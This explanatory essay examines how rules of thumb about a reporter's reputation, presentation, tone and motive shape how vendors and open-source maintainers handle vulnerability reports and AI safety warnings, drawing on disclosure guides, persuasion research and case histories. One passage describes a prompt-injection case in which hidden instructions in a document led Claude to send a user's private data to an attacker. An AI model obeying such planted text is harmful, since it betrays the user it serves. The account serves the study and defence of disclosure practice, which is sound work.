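# How credibility heuristics shape the response to AI safety warnings and vulnerability reports

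## How a warning or flaw report is received, and what a credibility heuristic is

Software companies, including those that make AI systems, rely partly on outsiders to find flaws in their products. Some outsiders privately report a specific defect to the company. Others publicly warn that a system, or the technology as a whole, could do serious harm. The people who receive these reports and warnings have to decide whether to believe them, usually without time to investigate them all. A credibility heuristic is a rule of thumb for making that decision from features other than the evidence, such as who sent the message or how well it is written.

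Most written procedures for receiving reports come from ordinary software security, which has had decades to develop them. AI companies have borrowed many of them, but the procedures do not always fit well.

### The vocabulary of disclosure

A flaw is any defect in an AI system that can cause harm, such as leaking private data or giving bad mental health advice. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone breach the system's security. The reporter is the person who finds the flaw and tells the vendor, the company or project responsible for the system.

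Many vendors publish a disclosure policy covering what outsiders may test, where to send findings and what to expect in return. The policy's scope is the systems and kinds of flaw on which the vendor accepts reports. The policy may also contain a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, who might otherwise face action under anti-hacking laws. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, includes sample wording for such a promise. Some vendors also run a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for valid vulnerability reports.

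Reporters have to choose when to go public. They can tell the vendor first and publish after a fix or an agreed delay, which is called coordinated disclosure, or publish without waiting for a fix, which is called full disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* argues for waiting because early publication can help attackers while users still have no way to protect themselves. But CISA acknowledges that attackers may find the vulnerability on their own during a long delay.

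Two common AI flaws are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text hidden in material an AI system reads, such as a web page, which the system then treats as an instruction. Users typically jailbreak a model in their own session, whereas prompt injection can let a stranger make the system act against its user. OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts some prompt injections but excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026).

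### One report, from arrival to publication

Suppose a reporter finds that hidden text on a web page can make a vendor's AI browsing agent send a user's private data to a stranger. Suppose also that the vendor takes reports through HackerOne, a leading bug bounty platform, and handles them roughly as GitLab does. GitLab is a software company that runs its bounty on HackerOne and publishes its internal procedure.

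An AI agent may assess a vulnerability report before any person reads it. According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, vendors can pay the platform for triage, the first sorting of reports into those to investigate and those to close. The agent assesses each report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. It can forward the report to HackerOne's validation team, ask the reporter for more information, or close the report as a duplicate, as spam, as not applicable or as merely informative. Otherwise, a human intake analyst reviews the report with the agent's assessment displayed beside it, so the first person to read the report may already see a verdict. HackerOne states that the agent does not override an analyst's judgment on validity, but this protects only the reports that reach an analyst.

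Open-source projects often have far fewer resources, and the person reading a report may be a volunteer maintainer. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2024) describes such reviewers as historically lacking a security background.

Next, a validation analyst tries the reproducer (the steps or code that make the reported failure happen again) and can ask the reporter questions. If the failure appears, the analyst writes a summary for the vendor with clear steps, a statement of impact, and a suggested severity and payment. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* says the company's security engineers "usually trust" the platform's validation and do not necessarily repeat it.

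Flaws in language models can be hard to reproduce because the same input can produce different outputs. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that reporters state how often the bad output appears. OpenAI requires that a prompt injection work at least 50% of the time. If attempts are independent, an analyst who tries three times will miss a flaw that appears in 50% of attempts one time in eight. For a flaw that appears in 5% of attempts, an analyst who tries ten times will miss it about 60% of the time. A failed reproduction is therefore weaker evidence against an AI flaw than against an ordinary bug that fails the same way every time.

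Deciding whether a report is in scope is separate from deciding whether it is true. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* advises settling scope first, since nobody needs to judge the credibility of a report that would be out of scope even if true. At GitLab, the security engineer makes the final decision on scope after HackerOne validates the report. The engineer then calculates severity with CVSS, a standard scoring formula whose inputs include how hard the attack is and whether the attacker needs an account. A colleague checks the score, and an internal council considers the bounty. These people are normally judging how much a confirmed failure matters.

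The engineer then imports the report into GitLab's internal tracker and alerts the product manager and engineering manager responsible for the affected feature. They see the flaw's severity, a due date for the fix and the steps to reproduce it. They also have new features to build. CISA advises vendors to prioritize fixes over new features when the risk warrants it, and to let the reporter check that the patch works.

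In the last step, the vendor publishes an advisory, often with a CVE identifier (an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities), and credits the reporter if the reporter agrees. GitLab waits 90 days after the patch before it makes the details public. The written process at an AI company looks much the same. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days, asks the reporter not to disclose the vulnerability while it works on a fix, and then agrees on a disclosure timeline with the reporter.

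Any of these people can misjudge a report. If a new report reveals that GitLab staff mishandled an earlier one, for instance by closing a real bug as informative, GitLab's rule is to reopen the old report and pay the new reporter a thank-you bounty. This rule only helps if a second person finds and reports the same bug. Reporters can also contest a closure, and GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* directs them to the platform's mediation, because GitLab's support staff cannot override triage decisions. In research on bounty hunters, Akgul found that communication problems, including unresponsive vendors and disputes, were their most substantial challenge.

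### The path of a public warning

A public warning, such as an open letter, an interview or a forecast, has no designated recipient who must acknowledge it or give a reason for rejecting it. It may concern what a future system might do, or evidence that only a company's staff can see. Journalists and editors decide whether to pass it on, based on the author's name, the argument and other experts' comments. Most of the public sees only a headline, a name and a quotation, while officials may get a briefing. None of them can run code that reproduces the problem, and if the danger lies in the future, there is nothing yet to reproduce.

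The usual methods for triaging vulnerability reports work poorly for AI safety warnings. CERT/CC tells analysts to judge whether a vulnerability exists separately from what the reporter claims about its impact, and to be more skeptical as the claimed impact grows more extreme. A warning of catastrophe may consist almost entirely of a claim about impact, so it would look weak by that standard even if it were right.

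Many AI flaws have been reported through a stopgap system, which the researcher Shayne Longpre describes in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). In Longpre's account, people either email the developer discreetly and hear nothing more, or post the flaw on social media to shame the company. Longpre complains that neither approach reliably gets the problem fixed.

### Read, believed, acted on

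The uptake of a warning or report has three steps: somebody reads it, believes it and acts on it. Psychologists have long separated the first two. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) draws on William McGuire's distinction between receiving a message, which means attending to and understanding it, and yielding to it. Action is a separate step because an organization can accept that a report is true and still do nothing.

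A report can be turned away before anyone reads it. Node.js, a widely used open-source project, received over 30 reports in the month from mid-December 2025, more than its security team could handle given how many were of low quality. The team responded by requiring a minimum Signal, a HackerOne measure of a reporter's track record (Node.js, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Since February 2026, newcomers without a Signal have had to contact the team on Slack instead of submitting through HackerOne.

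Failure at the second step is familiar. An analyst reads the report, cannot reproduce the problem and concludes that it is not real. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of failure at the third step from ordinary software. A reporter showed that a website revealed an internal file path. The problem was real, but the site was out of scope, and the reviewer closed the report as "informative".

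Statistics on rejected reports often blur these steps. Zheng and colleagues collected 9,942 published HackerOne reports, of which 1,400 were invalid. Their list of reasons for rejection includes findings that reviewers accepted as true but rated as low in impact, so a rejection does not always mean disbelief. The remaining 86% is not a confirmation rate, the share of incoming reports that a vendor accepts as real vulnerabilities, because the collection leaves out unpublished reports.

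### Two routes to a judgment

The standard account of how people judge messages comes from social psychology. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that persuasion takes one of two routes: a central route, where people weigh the arguments, and a peripheral route, where they respond to features other than the arguments, such as the speaker's standing. Which route people take depends on whether they are motivated and able to process the message carefully, according to Lumen Learning's textbook *Attitudes and Persuasion*. Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory at about the same time and called the two modes systematic and heuristic. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann noted in *Central and Peripheral Routes* (1983) that the two distinctions have much in common.

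*A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) explains when people switch from using heuristics to examining the arguments. People prefer heuristics, which take less effort, as long as these give them the confidence they want. If they don't, people who have the time and knowledge start to examine the arguments. An analyst may close a report of a trivial bug after a glance, yet spend a day on a claim that every customer's data is exposed, because a mistake there would do much more harm. An analyst who has the motive but lacks the time or expertise has to rely on cues, the features that a heuristic uses.

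Simple rules save effort, but Chaiken pointed out that people who rely on them too heavily will accept some claims they would have rejected on scrutiny and reject some they would have accepted. Motives can also affect which rule people use. According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood, a person defending a position may invoke "experts know best" when the expert agrees and distrust of outsiders when the expert does not, mostly without noticing. A vendor's staff could easily do this when they have a launch date to protect.

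Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue for one route rather than two, with cues and arguments both serving as evidence for a conclusion. If they are right, a reporter's good record is evidence that is quick to read. The word "heuristic" can make relying on it sound like a mistake, even when the inference is sensible.

### The four cues

Reputation is the easiest cue to observe because HackerOne scores it numerically. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a new reporter starts at 100 points, gains 7 for a report that the vendor accepts, and loses 5 for one closed as not applicable or 10 for spam. HackerOne limits how many reports a low scorer can submit, so a wrongly closed report can make it harder for the reporter to submit another. CERT/CC allows an analyst who cannot reproduce a vulnerability to consider the reporter's reputation when judging the claim.

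Presentation is how a report is written and laid out. CERT/CC counts it against a report if it rambles and tells a story instead of describing the vulnerability. It deliberately doesn't count bad grammar or spelling against a report, since many reporters are not writing in their first language.

Tone is how measured, alarmed or hostile the sender sounds when making the claim. For example, a report might announce dire consequences from a bug anyone could have found quickly, which CERT/CC also treats as a warning sign.

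The last cue is the sender's apparent motive. If a report ends with an offer to sell the vendor a security product, the analyst has reason to doubt the rest of it, though the vulnerability may still exist.

CERT/CC lists a working reproducer among the indicators of credibility, alongside features of style and track record. But an analyst who runs the reproducer is examining the evidence itself, so it is not a cue in this sense. Some indicators are borderline, such as misused technical terms, which are a matter of presentation but also suggest that the reporter may have misunderstood what happened.

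People who study or handle reports and warnings hold three main views on how these cues affect the response. The first is that readers skip or disbelieve sound reports because of who sent them and how they are written. The second is that readers short of time are right to filter by reputation and presentation, because these cues track quality well enough and checking every report would take too much work. The third is that credibility matters less than the other two views suppose, because scope rules and the vendor's interests determine whether anyone acts, even on a report that everyone believes.

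## The view that sound reports are lost because of who sends them and how they read

The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the best-known account of how a true statement can be disbelieved because of who makes it. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) argues that listeners have to estimate how far to trust a speaker, and that they use social stereotypes as heuristics to do it. This can be entirely proper, but if the stereotype contains a prejudice against the speaker, the listener will believe the speaker less than the evidence warrants. Fricker calls this shortfall a credibility deficit, and she calls a deficit that comes from prejudice a testimonial injustice.

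Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. His lawyer shows that whoever beat the accuser led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The white jurors convict him anyway, and Fricker stresses that they genuinely don't believe him. Prejudice usually has a smaller effect, lowering a speaker's credibility somewhat, but sometimes that is enough that the listener doesn't accept a claim they otherwise would have.

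### What carries over to flaw reports

Fricker counts writing as testimony, and one example in the chapter is close to triage. In it, a panel of journal referees dislikes a certain research method and so gives too little credit to authors who use it. In triage, even a slight doubt about an unknown sender can settle a borderline case. Wrongly closing a report also harms the vendor, which still has the flaw.

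Fricker's charge of injustice applies less well to the triage of reports, because she reserves the word for misjudgments that come from prejudice. If a philosopher discounts a colleague's opinion on ethics because a web search wrongly suggested that the colleague is a medic, Fricker calls this an innocent error. She holds that even a hopelessly careless search would not make it an injustice. An analyst who closes a sound report because it looks like earlier bad ones has probably made the same sort of mistake. Prejudice about nationality or sex could still affect triage when a name or writing style reveals them, but many misjudgments can be explained without it.

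Fricker points out that credibility is not generally scarce, because a listener can believe one speaker without having less belief left for the next. The listener's duty is therefore simply to match trust to the evidence. But an analyst's time is scarce, and time spent on one report is unavailable for others. However, an analyst who has a reproducer doesn't have to trust the reporter at all.

The strongest argument that vendors lose sound reports is that the cues they use to judge credibility mostly measure whether the sender belongs to the security profession. This argument doesn't require accusing anyone of bigotry. Professionals know where to send a report, how much detail to include and how to sound. Someone who stumbles on a flaw may know none of this, and anyone can stumble on one, especially in AI products, which people operate in ordinary language. The first person to notice that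 a chatbot gives dangerous mental health advice may well be a parent or a teacher.

### Reports that looked like customer complaints

In August 2013 Khalil Shreateh, a Palestinian security researcher, found a way to post on the Facebook page of someone who was not his friend. He told Facebook's bug bounty team and linked to a test post he had made on the page of a woman who went to college with Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive. According to The Verge, a Facebook engineer replied "I am sorry this is not a bug" and did not ask for more information. Shreateh then posted on Zuckerberg's own page, apologizing for the intrusion and saying he had no other choice. Within minutes another engineer asked him for details. Stern (2013) reported in *Researcher Hacks Mark Zuckerberg's Facebook Timeline to Report Bug* that Facebook fixed the flaw that week.

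Accounts of what went wrong differ. Matt Jones, a Facebook engineer, said on a forum that Shreateh had submitted only a link to the post. But The Verge, describing a copy of his email, reported that he had attached a screenshot and warned that staff might not be able to open the link, because the woman showed her posts only to friends. Jones also suggested that Shreateh's English was hard to follow. Joe Sullivan, Facebook's security chief, denied that language was the problem. In a statement quoted by The Next Web, he blamed the lack of detail, which "made it look like yet another misrouted user report".

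In his explanation, Sullivan came close to saying that presentation misled the team, since somebody classified the report by what it resembled. In Facebook's defense, Shreateh had not shown how to reproduce the bug. A screenshot shows that a post exists but not how it got there, and Jones said that the company received hundreds of reports every day, as TahawulTech reported. Those would be good reasons to ask Shreateh a question or put his report at the back of the queue, but poor ones for telling him there was no bug. Sullivan conceded that the team had been "too hasty and dismissive".

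Facebook paid Shreateh nothing because he had tested the flaw on real people's accounts without permission, but it promised to explain more clearly what it needs to confirm a bug. A Facebook spokesperson told Threatpost that Shreateh later reported more bugs in the way the company wanted and received bounties for them, so he could evidently find real bugs but had to learn how to report them.

In January 2019, Grant Thompson, a 14-year-old in Arizona, discovered that a caller using Apple's FaceTime could listen through another person's iPhone before that person answered. His mother, Michele Thompson, told Euronews (2019) that she was doubtful until he demonstrated it on her phone. She then spent about a week trying to alert Apple. According to CNN (2019), she emailed, phoned, tweeted at the chief executive and sent a fax on her law firm's letterhead. The Washington Times (2019) quoted one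 tweet in which she introduced herself as "just a mom of a teenager".

9to5Mac's *Apple exec met with teenager who found FaceTime bug* (2019) recounts that Apple's support staff told her to file a formal bug report, which required her to register as a developer first. On Friday, January 25, she emailed a report and a video to a representative of Apple's product security department. She had heard nothing by Monday, when other users found the same bug and posted videos of it. Apple switched off group calls that day. It later released a fix, sent an executive to the family's home, and gave them a payment and a gift toward Grant's education, whose size it did not disclose to Fortune (2019).

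Apple's slow response to a teenager and his mother was more likely due to poor routing than to disbelief. For most of the week, it seems, nobody who could test the bug knew about it. The mother guessed that Apple had doubted her because it hears from "all sorts of kooks", but Apple did not answer CNN's questions about her report. Katie Moussouris, who advises companies on working with hackers, told CNN that Apple had a clear reporting channel, but that it was probably obvious only to people in the security industry. The support and social media teams did not know how to help an outsider get past the obstacles. Moussouris added that investigating a complex bug can take days even when the report reaches the right people at once, so the silence from Friday to Monday is weak evidence that Apple dismissed the report.

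Michele Thompson's report of the FaceTime bug seems to have failed at the first step, before anyone at Apple considered whether to believe it. Who she was still mattered, because a professional would have known where to send the video. Thompson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that staff could have confirmed the bug "within two minutes" (*14-year-old's FaceTime bug discovery could rattle Apple*, 2019).

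### Suspicious motives

A sender who knows the profession well can still arouse distrust. In March 2018 CTS Labs, a little-known security firm, announced more than a dozen vulnerabilities in AMD processors. It had given AMD about a day's notice instead of the usual 60 or 90 days (Cutress, 2018, *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits*). The firm's website gave almost no technical detail but included a disclaimer that the report was not investment advice. Meanwhile, a company called Viceroy Research used the findings to argue that AMD was worth "$0.00". Viceroy had bet on AMD's share price falling, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's supposed chip security flaws are being called into question*, though its founder said he had received the report from an anonymous source.

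The vulnerabilities existed, though many people doubted it. Before the announcement, CTS Labs had sent its full report and code to Trail of Bits, whose *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirmed that the code worked as described on the hardware tested. A week after the announcement, AMD acknowledged the vulnerabilities and promised patches within weeks.

In the meantime, the reviewer's standing made the claims believable. The security company Tenable said that without Trail of Bits, they "would have been difficult to take seriously". SecurityWeek reported that CTS Labs had paid for that review, so a sufficiently suspicious reader could have discounted it too. A second reviewer, Check Point Research, took no money. *Check Point Responds to AMD Flaws* (2018) called the manner of publication "very irresponsible" but argued that the findings might deserve discussion regardless of how CTS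 Labs had handled them. A lone reporter with the same evidence and no budget for reviewers would have had a harder time being believed.

The skeptics were partly right, though. An attacker needs administrator access to exploit any of the vulnerabilities, and so must already have extensive control of the machine. AMD emphasized this when it confirmed them, according to ADMIN Magazine's *AMD Confirms CTS Labs Vulnerability Reports*. SecurityWeek noted that many people in the industry still thought CTS Labs had greatly exaggerated the severity. A financial motive gives someone a reason to exaggerate a vulnerability, but a weaker reason to invent one when the vendor can check. Readers would therefore have done well to follow CERT/CC's advice and judge whether the vulnerabilities existed separately from their claimed impact.

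The doubts about Dan Kaminsky's 2008 discovery were also partly about motive. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), Kaminsky was looking for a better way to stream video when he found a fundamental flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which matches website names to numeric addresses. Attackers could use the flaw to send people to fake versions of real sites. On March 31 Kaminsky briefed 16 experts in person at a Microsoft office near Seattle, and by his account in Santa Clara Magazine, everyone agreed that the flaw was really bad.

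Vendors released patches together on July 8. Kaminsky kept the technical details secret so that companies could update their systems before attackers worked out how to exploit the flaw. Other security researchers therefore had no way to check the alarming announcement, and some suspected Kaminsky of repackaging old work. In a mailing-list post the next day, Paul Hoffman (2008) praised Kaminsky's handling of the problem but objected to calling it a discovery, since a public draft on resisting forged DNS answers dated from January 2007. Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano, the most vocal critic, retracted his criticism after hearing the details.

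Briefing the skeptics was also risky. Later that month someone at Matasano, which by then knew the details, published them on the company's blog, and Ptacek had to apologize, CircleID reported. The post came down quickly, but copies had already spread.

Kaminsky's peers behaved much as theories of persuasion would predict. Those who saw the evidence agreed, while some who could not see it relied on guesses about Kaminsky's motives. But the DNS flaw is a weak example of a lost report, because the vendors who had to fix it had believed Kaminsky months earlier. If anything, reputation helped. Kaminsky persuaded experts to fly to Seattle, one of them from Finland, without telling most of them why, which a stranger could hardly have done.

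### An AI report closed within an hour

AI vendors have also closed sound reports. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that hidden instructions in a document could make Anthropic's Claude send a user's private data to an attacker, a case of prompt injection. He reported it through HackerOne on October 25. An hour later Rehberger received a reply that the report was out of scope because it concerned a model safety issue, according to *Claude Pirate*, his own account on Embrace The Red. On October 30 Anthropic confirmed that such vulnerabilities were in scope and that it had closed the report by mistake, which it attributed to a problem in its process. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic reversed its decision after Rehberger had published the finding.

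The case shows that a vendor can wrongly reject an AI vulnerability report very quickly, but it is weak evidence about credibility heuristics. The stated reason concerned the kind of flaw, and nothing in Rehberger's account suggests that anyone doubted the attack worked or judged the report by who sent it or how it was written. The security firm PromptArmor later demonstrated a similar attack on Claude Cowork, a newer Anthropic product, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

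### What reporters complain about

The most detailed survey evidence on how common experiences like these are comes from people who report bugs in ordinary software. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) first asked 56 bounty hunters to list what made the work difficult or worthwhile. Thirty mentioned slow or missing responses, and 26 mentioned responses they found unsatisfactory, such as a lower severity rating than they expected. The researchers then asked 159 hunters to rate each factor and interviewed 24 people about their reasons.

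To rank the challenges, the researchers used a statistical model that gives each one a "worth". The probability that a hunter considers challenge *j* more serious than challenge *k* is

$$P(j > k) = \frac{\pi_j}{\pi_j + \pi_k}$$

where π is the worth. Poor responsiveness came first at 0.130, followed by dissatisfaction with responses at 0.120. Communication difficulties, including weak language skills, came last at 0.014. By the formula, a hunter would consider poor responsiveness the more serious of the two about 90% of the time.

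This ranking only partly supports the idea that vendors dismiss reports because of who sends them. The main complaint is silence, and a vendor may be silent because it is short of staff. Language ranks low, which suggests that imperfect English is a smaller handicap than Shreateh's story might imply. However, the researchers probably found most of the 159 hunters by contacting people who already had a published bug report, so the sample would leave out anyone whose English had kept them from ever getting a report accepted.

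The interviews offer more support for the view. Nine of the 24 interviewees, including some with strong reputations, said that vendors don't, or wouldn't, take reporters seriously if they lack a reputation. Beginners therefore have trouble earning one. Eight said that assessors misunderstand reports, sometimes because they don't read them thoroughly or can't follow the technical details. One described programs that close valid reports as "not applicable", give no reason and then ignore any comments.

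The reporters were judging their own work, and some of the reports they consider valid may not have been. Akgul and colleagues also caution against using the interview counts to measure how common a problem is, because each person had time to discuss only some of the 54 factors. Nine interviewees partly blamed hunters, and six of them said that reports are sometimes unclear.

### The cases people remember

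One objection to these stories is that people remember them because the reporter turned out to be right. A company that correctly ignores a mistaken report from a teenager doesn't make the news, while a heuristic that is right 99 times out of 100 will still produce some embarrassing failures that do. The famous cases also don't all show the same failure. Of the four from ordinary software, only Shreateh's is a clear example of a vendor reading a sound report and rejecting it.

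The number of public stories is therefore a very poor guide to the number of mistakes. The number of stories depends on how many reports vendors close, what share of those are sound, and how often a wrongly closed report becomes public. Suppose vendors close 100,000 reports. If 0.1% of them, or 100, are sound and one in 25 of those becomes public, there will be four stories. There will also be four if 10% of them, or 10,000, are sound and one in 2,500 of those becomes public.

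Holders of this view can reply that sound reports may well be lost without anyone finding out, because a rejected reporter is vindicated only in unusual circumstances. Shreateh could demonstrate the bug on the chief executive's own page. Strangers found the Thompsons' bug by chance within days, and CTS Labs could afford an outside reviewer. A reporter with a less dramatic flaw and no audience will often give up. Some can't publish, since bounty programs may restrict disclosure or require a nondisclosure agreement. Others never send a report: two of the hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed said they may hold back potential bugs to avoid arguments about scope. The survey probably also missed people who wanted to take part in bug bounties but never managed to.

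AI flaws may leave even less evidence. A vendor can replace a model within months, and the new version may behave differently. If an analyst fails to reproduce a flaw and closes the report, the flaw may be gone by the time anyone else looks, and the reporter will have no way to prove it existed.

Still, there would be no trace whether vendors had lost many sound reports or almost none, so the lack of one is not evidence of large losses. A vendor could estimate how many it has lost by having an experienced analyst retest a random sample of its closed reports, with plenty of time and without seeing who sent them. The sample would include reports whose senders never complained, which are the ones the two sides disagree about.

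## The view that readers short of time are right to filter by reputation and presentation

Retesting closed reports takes hours of an experienced person's time, and many projects have none to spare. People who defend filtering argue from this shortage. A team that cannot read every report will leave some sound ones unread even if it takes them in order of arrival, so it needs some way to choose what to read first.

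The maintainers of curl, an open-source tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, face this shortage of time. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg estimates that curl has about 30 billion installations, but only seven maintainers handled its security reports when he wrote *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several of them. Most reports turned out not to describe a security problem.

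### What a filter gains and what it costs

Suppose a team receives 100 reports, of which 5 are valid, and has time to read 10. If it chooses 10 at random, it will find 0.5 valid reports on average. Suppose also that some cue, such as the reporter's good track record, accompanies 80% of valid reports and 20% of invalid ones. Then 4 valid reports and 19 invalid ones have the cue. If the team reads 10 of those 23, it will find about 1.7 valid reports on average, more than three times as many.

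Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, explains the gain:

$$\frac{P(\text{valid} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{invalid} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{valid})}{P(\text{invalid})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{valid})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{invalid})}$$

The odds that a report is valid start at 5 to 95. The cue is four times as common among valid reports as among invalid ones, so seeing it raises the odds to 20 to 95. A report with the cue is still invalid more than 80% of the time, so the cue is a good reason to read a report first but not enough to justify believing it.

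With the filter, however, the team never considers one valid report in five. Random selection gives every valid report a 10% chance of reaching a reader, while the filter gives the four that carry the cue a 43% chance each and the fifth no chance. If the cue is a track record, the fifth report probably came from a newcomer, and newcomers will lose out in every batch.

A team could reduce this problem by reading eight reports with the cue and two drawn at random from the other 77. It would find about 1.4 valid reports per batch instead of 1.7. But the two random reports would include a valid one only about once in 40 batches, so the team would be slow to learn how many valid reports it was missing.

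The filter stops working if people who send invalid reports learn to imitate the cue. If 80% of invalid reports carry it too, the team has 80 reports to choose from, 4 of them valid, and reading 10 finds 0.5 on average, which is no better than choosing at random. The team also never reads the fifth valid report. The case for filtering also weakens as the team gets more time. A team that could read all 100 reports would find five valid ones without the filter and four with it.

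### Goldman's argument for relying on track records

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree. He argues that relying on a track record can be reasonable even for someone who cannot judge the claim itself. His novices may lack time rather than ability, so the argument also covers a maintainer who could check a report if they had a few hours.

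Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar assessments, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Track records may be the best of these, but a novice who can't tell whether an expert's answer is right today would seem unable to tell whether past answers were right either. Goldman answers that some claims become easy to check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in town that day can see for themselves. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have special knowledge, and a novice can conclude this without learning any astronomy.

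Vulnerability reports partly fit this pattern. A busy maintainer may be unable to tell at a glance whether a new report is right, but once the vendor has reproduced the failure and shipped a fix, everyone can see that the report was right. HackerOne's reputation points track such outcomes. Rejected reports fit less well, because an analyst's mistaken rejection becomes part of the reporter's record, whereas an eclipse happens regardless of what people thought of the prediction.

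Goldman concedes that novices only occasionally know the experts' track records. This is a serious limitation at curl, where most reports come from people who have never submitted anything to the project before, many of them under pseudonyms, as Stenberg writes in a guide for reporters in the security *Category Archives* of his blog. Goldman partly addresses the problem by arguing that experts with a proven record lend some credibility to the people they train. A new employee of a security firm that has many confirmed findings would therefore deserve some trust from the start, but a beginner working alone gets no such help.

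Goldman offers much less support for judging by presentation. An expert who rebuts every objection while a rival answers none has shown some sign of greater knowledge. But a well-coached witness can also sound quick and fluent, and Goldman denies that "stylistic polish" is a true indicator of expertise. Filtering by presentation therefore needs a separate argument, for instance that people with nothing to report seldom make the effort to write a clear, detailed report. That argument depends on such reports being hard to write, and AI has made writing them easy. We would need data to tell whether good writing still separates valid reports from invalid ones.

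Goldman also considers an expert's motives fair evidence. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In a bug bounty, however, nearly all reporters have the same financial interest, so their motives give a maintainer little basis for ranking them.

A maintainer may also be impressed when several people report the same problem. Suppose reporters X and Y both claim that a vulnerability V exists. On Goldman's analysis, the strength of their combined evidence is

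$$\frac{P(X \mid V)}{P(X \mid \neg V)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, V)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg V)}$$

where X and Y stand for each reporter making the claim. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when the claim is false as when it is true, the second fraction equals 1 and Y's report adds nothing. Two strangers who run the same AI tool on the same code may come close to this. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) mention duplicates from people who run the same tools.

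### What open-source maintainers find hard

In early 2024, Ayala and colleagues surveyed 51 maintainers about their experience of reviewing bug bounty reports. All 51 worked on projects that had received valid reports through huntr, a bug bounty platform, and 38 had no security background. The researchers then asked 90 maintainers from a wider group of projects to rate the 40 benefits, challenges and platform features drawn from the first survey, and interviewed 17.

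Maintainers listed low-quality reports and spam more often than any other challenge, but ranked them only fifth in importance. Reporters who care about money or getting a CVE rather than making the software secure ranked first, and pressure to review reports quickly ranked second. Ayala and colleagues used the same statistical model that Akgul and colleagues used for bounty hunters. It gives these reporters' motives a worth of 0.141 and low-quality reports and spam a worth of 0.094, so a maintainer would rate the motives as the bigger problem about 60% of the time.

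The interviews help to explain this ranking. Ten of the 17 interviewees blamed the pursuit of bounties and CVEs for the large number of poor reports, and 11 had received reports that overstated a bug's severity. One worried that a reporter who got no immediate reply might publish or exploit the vulnerability. These maintainers had practical reasons to care about who sent a report as well as whether the bug was real.

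Maintainers most wanted a way to ask security experts or other maintainers for help. Better ways to measure reporters' reputations ranked second, and a rule that every report must include a working demonstration of the bug ranked fourth. Based on their worth scores (0.145 and 0.106), a maintainer would choose the reputation feature over the rule about 58% of the time. One interviewee described reputation as a guide to how trustworthy or capable a reporter is, but added that it can also hurt them.

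The study is good evidence that maintainers want to know more about reporters, but it did not test whether knowing more would improve their decisions. Their top choice suggests many would prefer help checking the claim itself. Their impressions of reporters may also be biased. Seven interviewees brought up "software ego", a maintainer's pride in the project, and some admitted feeling attacked when a report came in. A maintainer who feels attacked could easily mistake a blunt reporter for a dishonest one.

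### curl's bug bounty and the flood of AI-written reports

curl launched its bug bounty through HackerOne in April 2019. LWN, a news site that covers Linux and free software, reported that rewards ran from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Over nearly seven years the program paid out more than $100,000 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Before 2025 the confirmation rate was above 15%, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

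In 2025 the project received a flood of worthless AI-written reports, which maintainers called "AI slop". In one report from Stenberg's slides, the faulty function, the debugging session and the crash were all made up. The slides list a confident tone and excessive politeness among the features of such reports, so confidence and courtesy had become reasons for suspicion.

In May 2025 Stenberg announced that curl would instantly ban anyone who submitted a report the team considered AI slop. In a statement quoted by OSnews, he added that the team had not yet seen one valid report made with AI help. Somebody has to read a report before banning its submitter, so a ban saves time only if that person would have submitted another. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that by July AI slop made up about 20% of submissions, and only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be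 genuine vulnerabilities.

In January 2026 Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying for reports at the end of the month. The team was spending time and energy debunking false reports, which he said took "a serious mental toll". He hoped that ending the payments would give people less reason to invent vulnerabilities. HackerOne's reputation system and the program's settings had not kept bad reports out.

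Stenberg, one of the most vocal critics of junk reports, also rejected a popular suggestion to charge reporters a small fee, partly because it would deter some people with real findings. His slides for a talk on February 1, when junk reports were at their peak, listed instant bans and public shaming among curl's responses to bad reports, but also included the line "We want everyone to be able to report issues".

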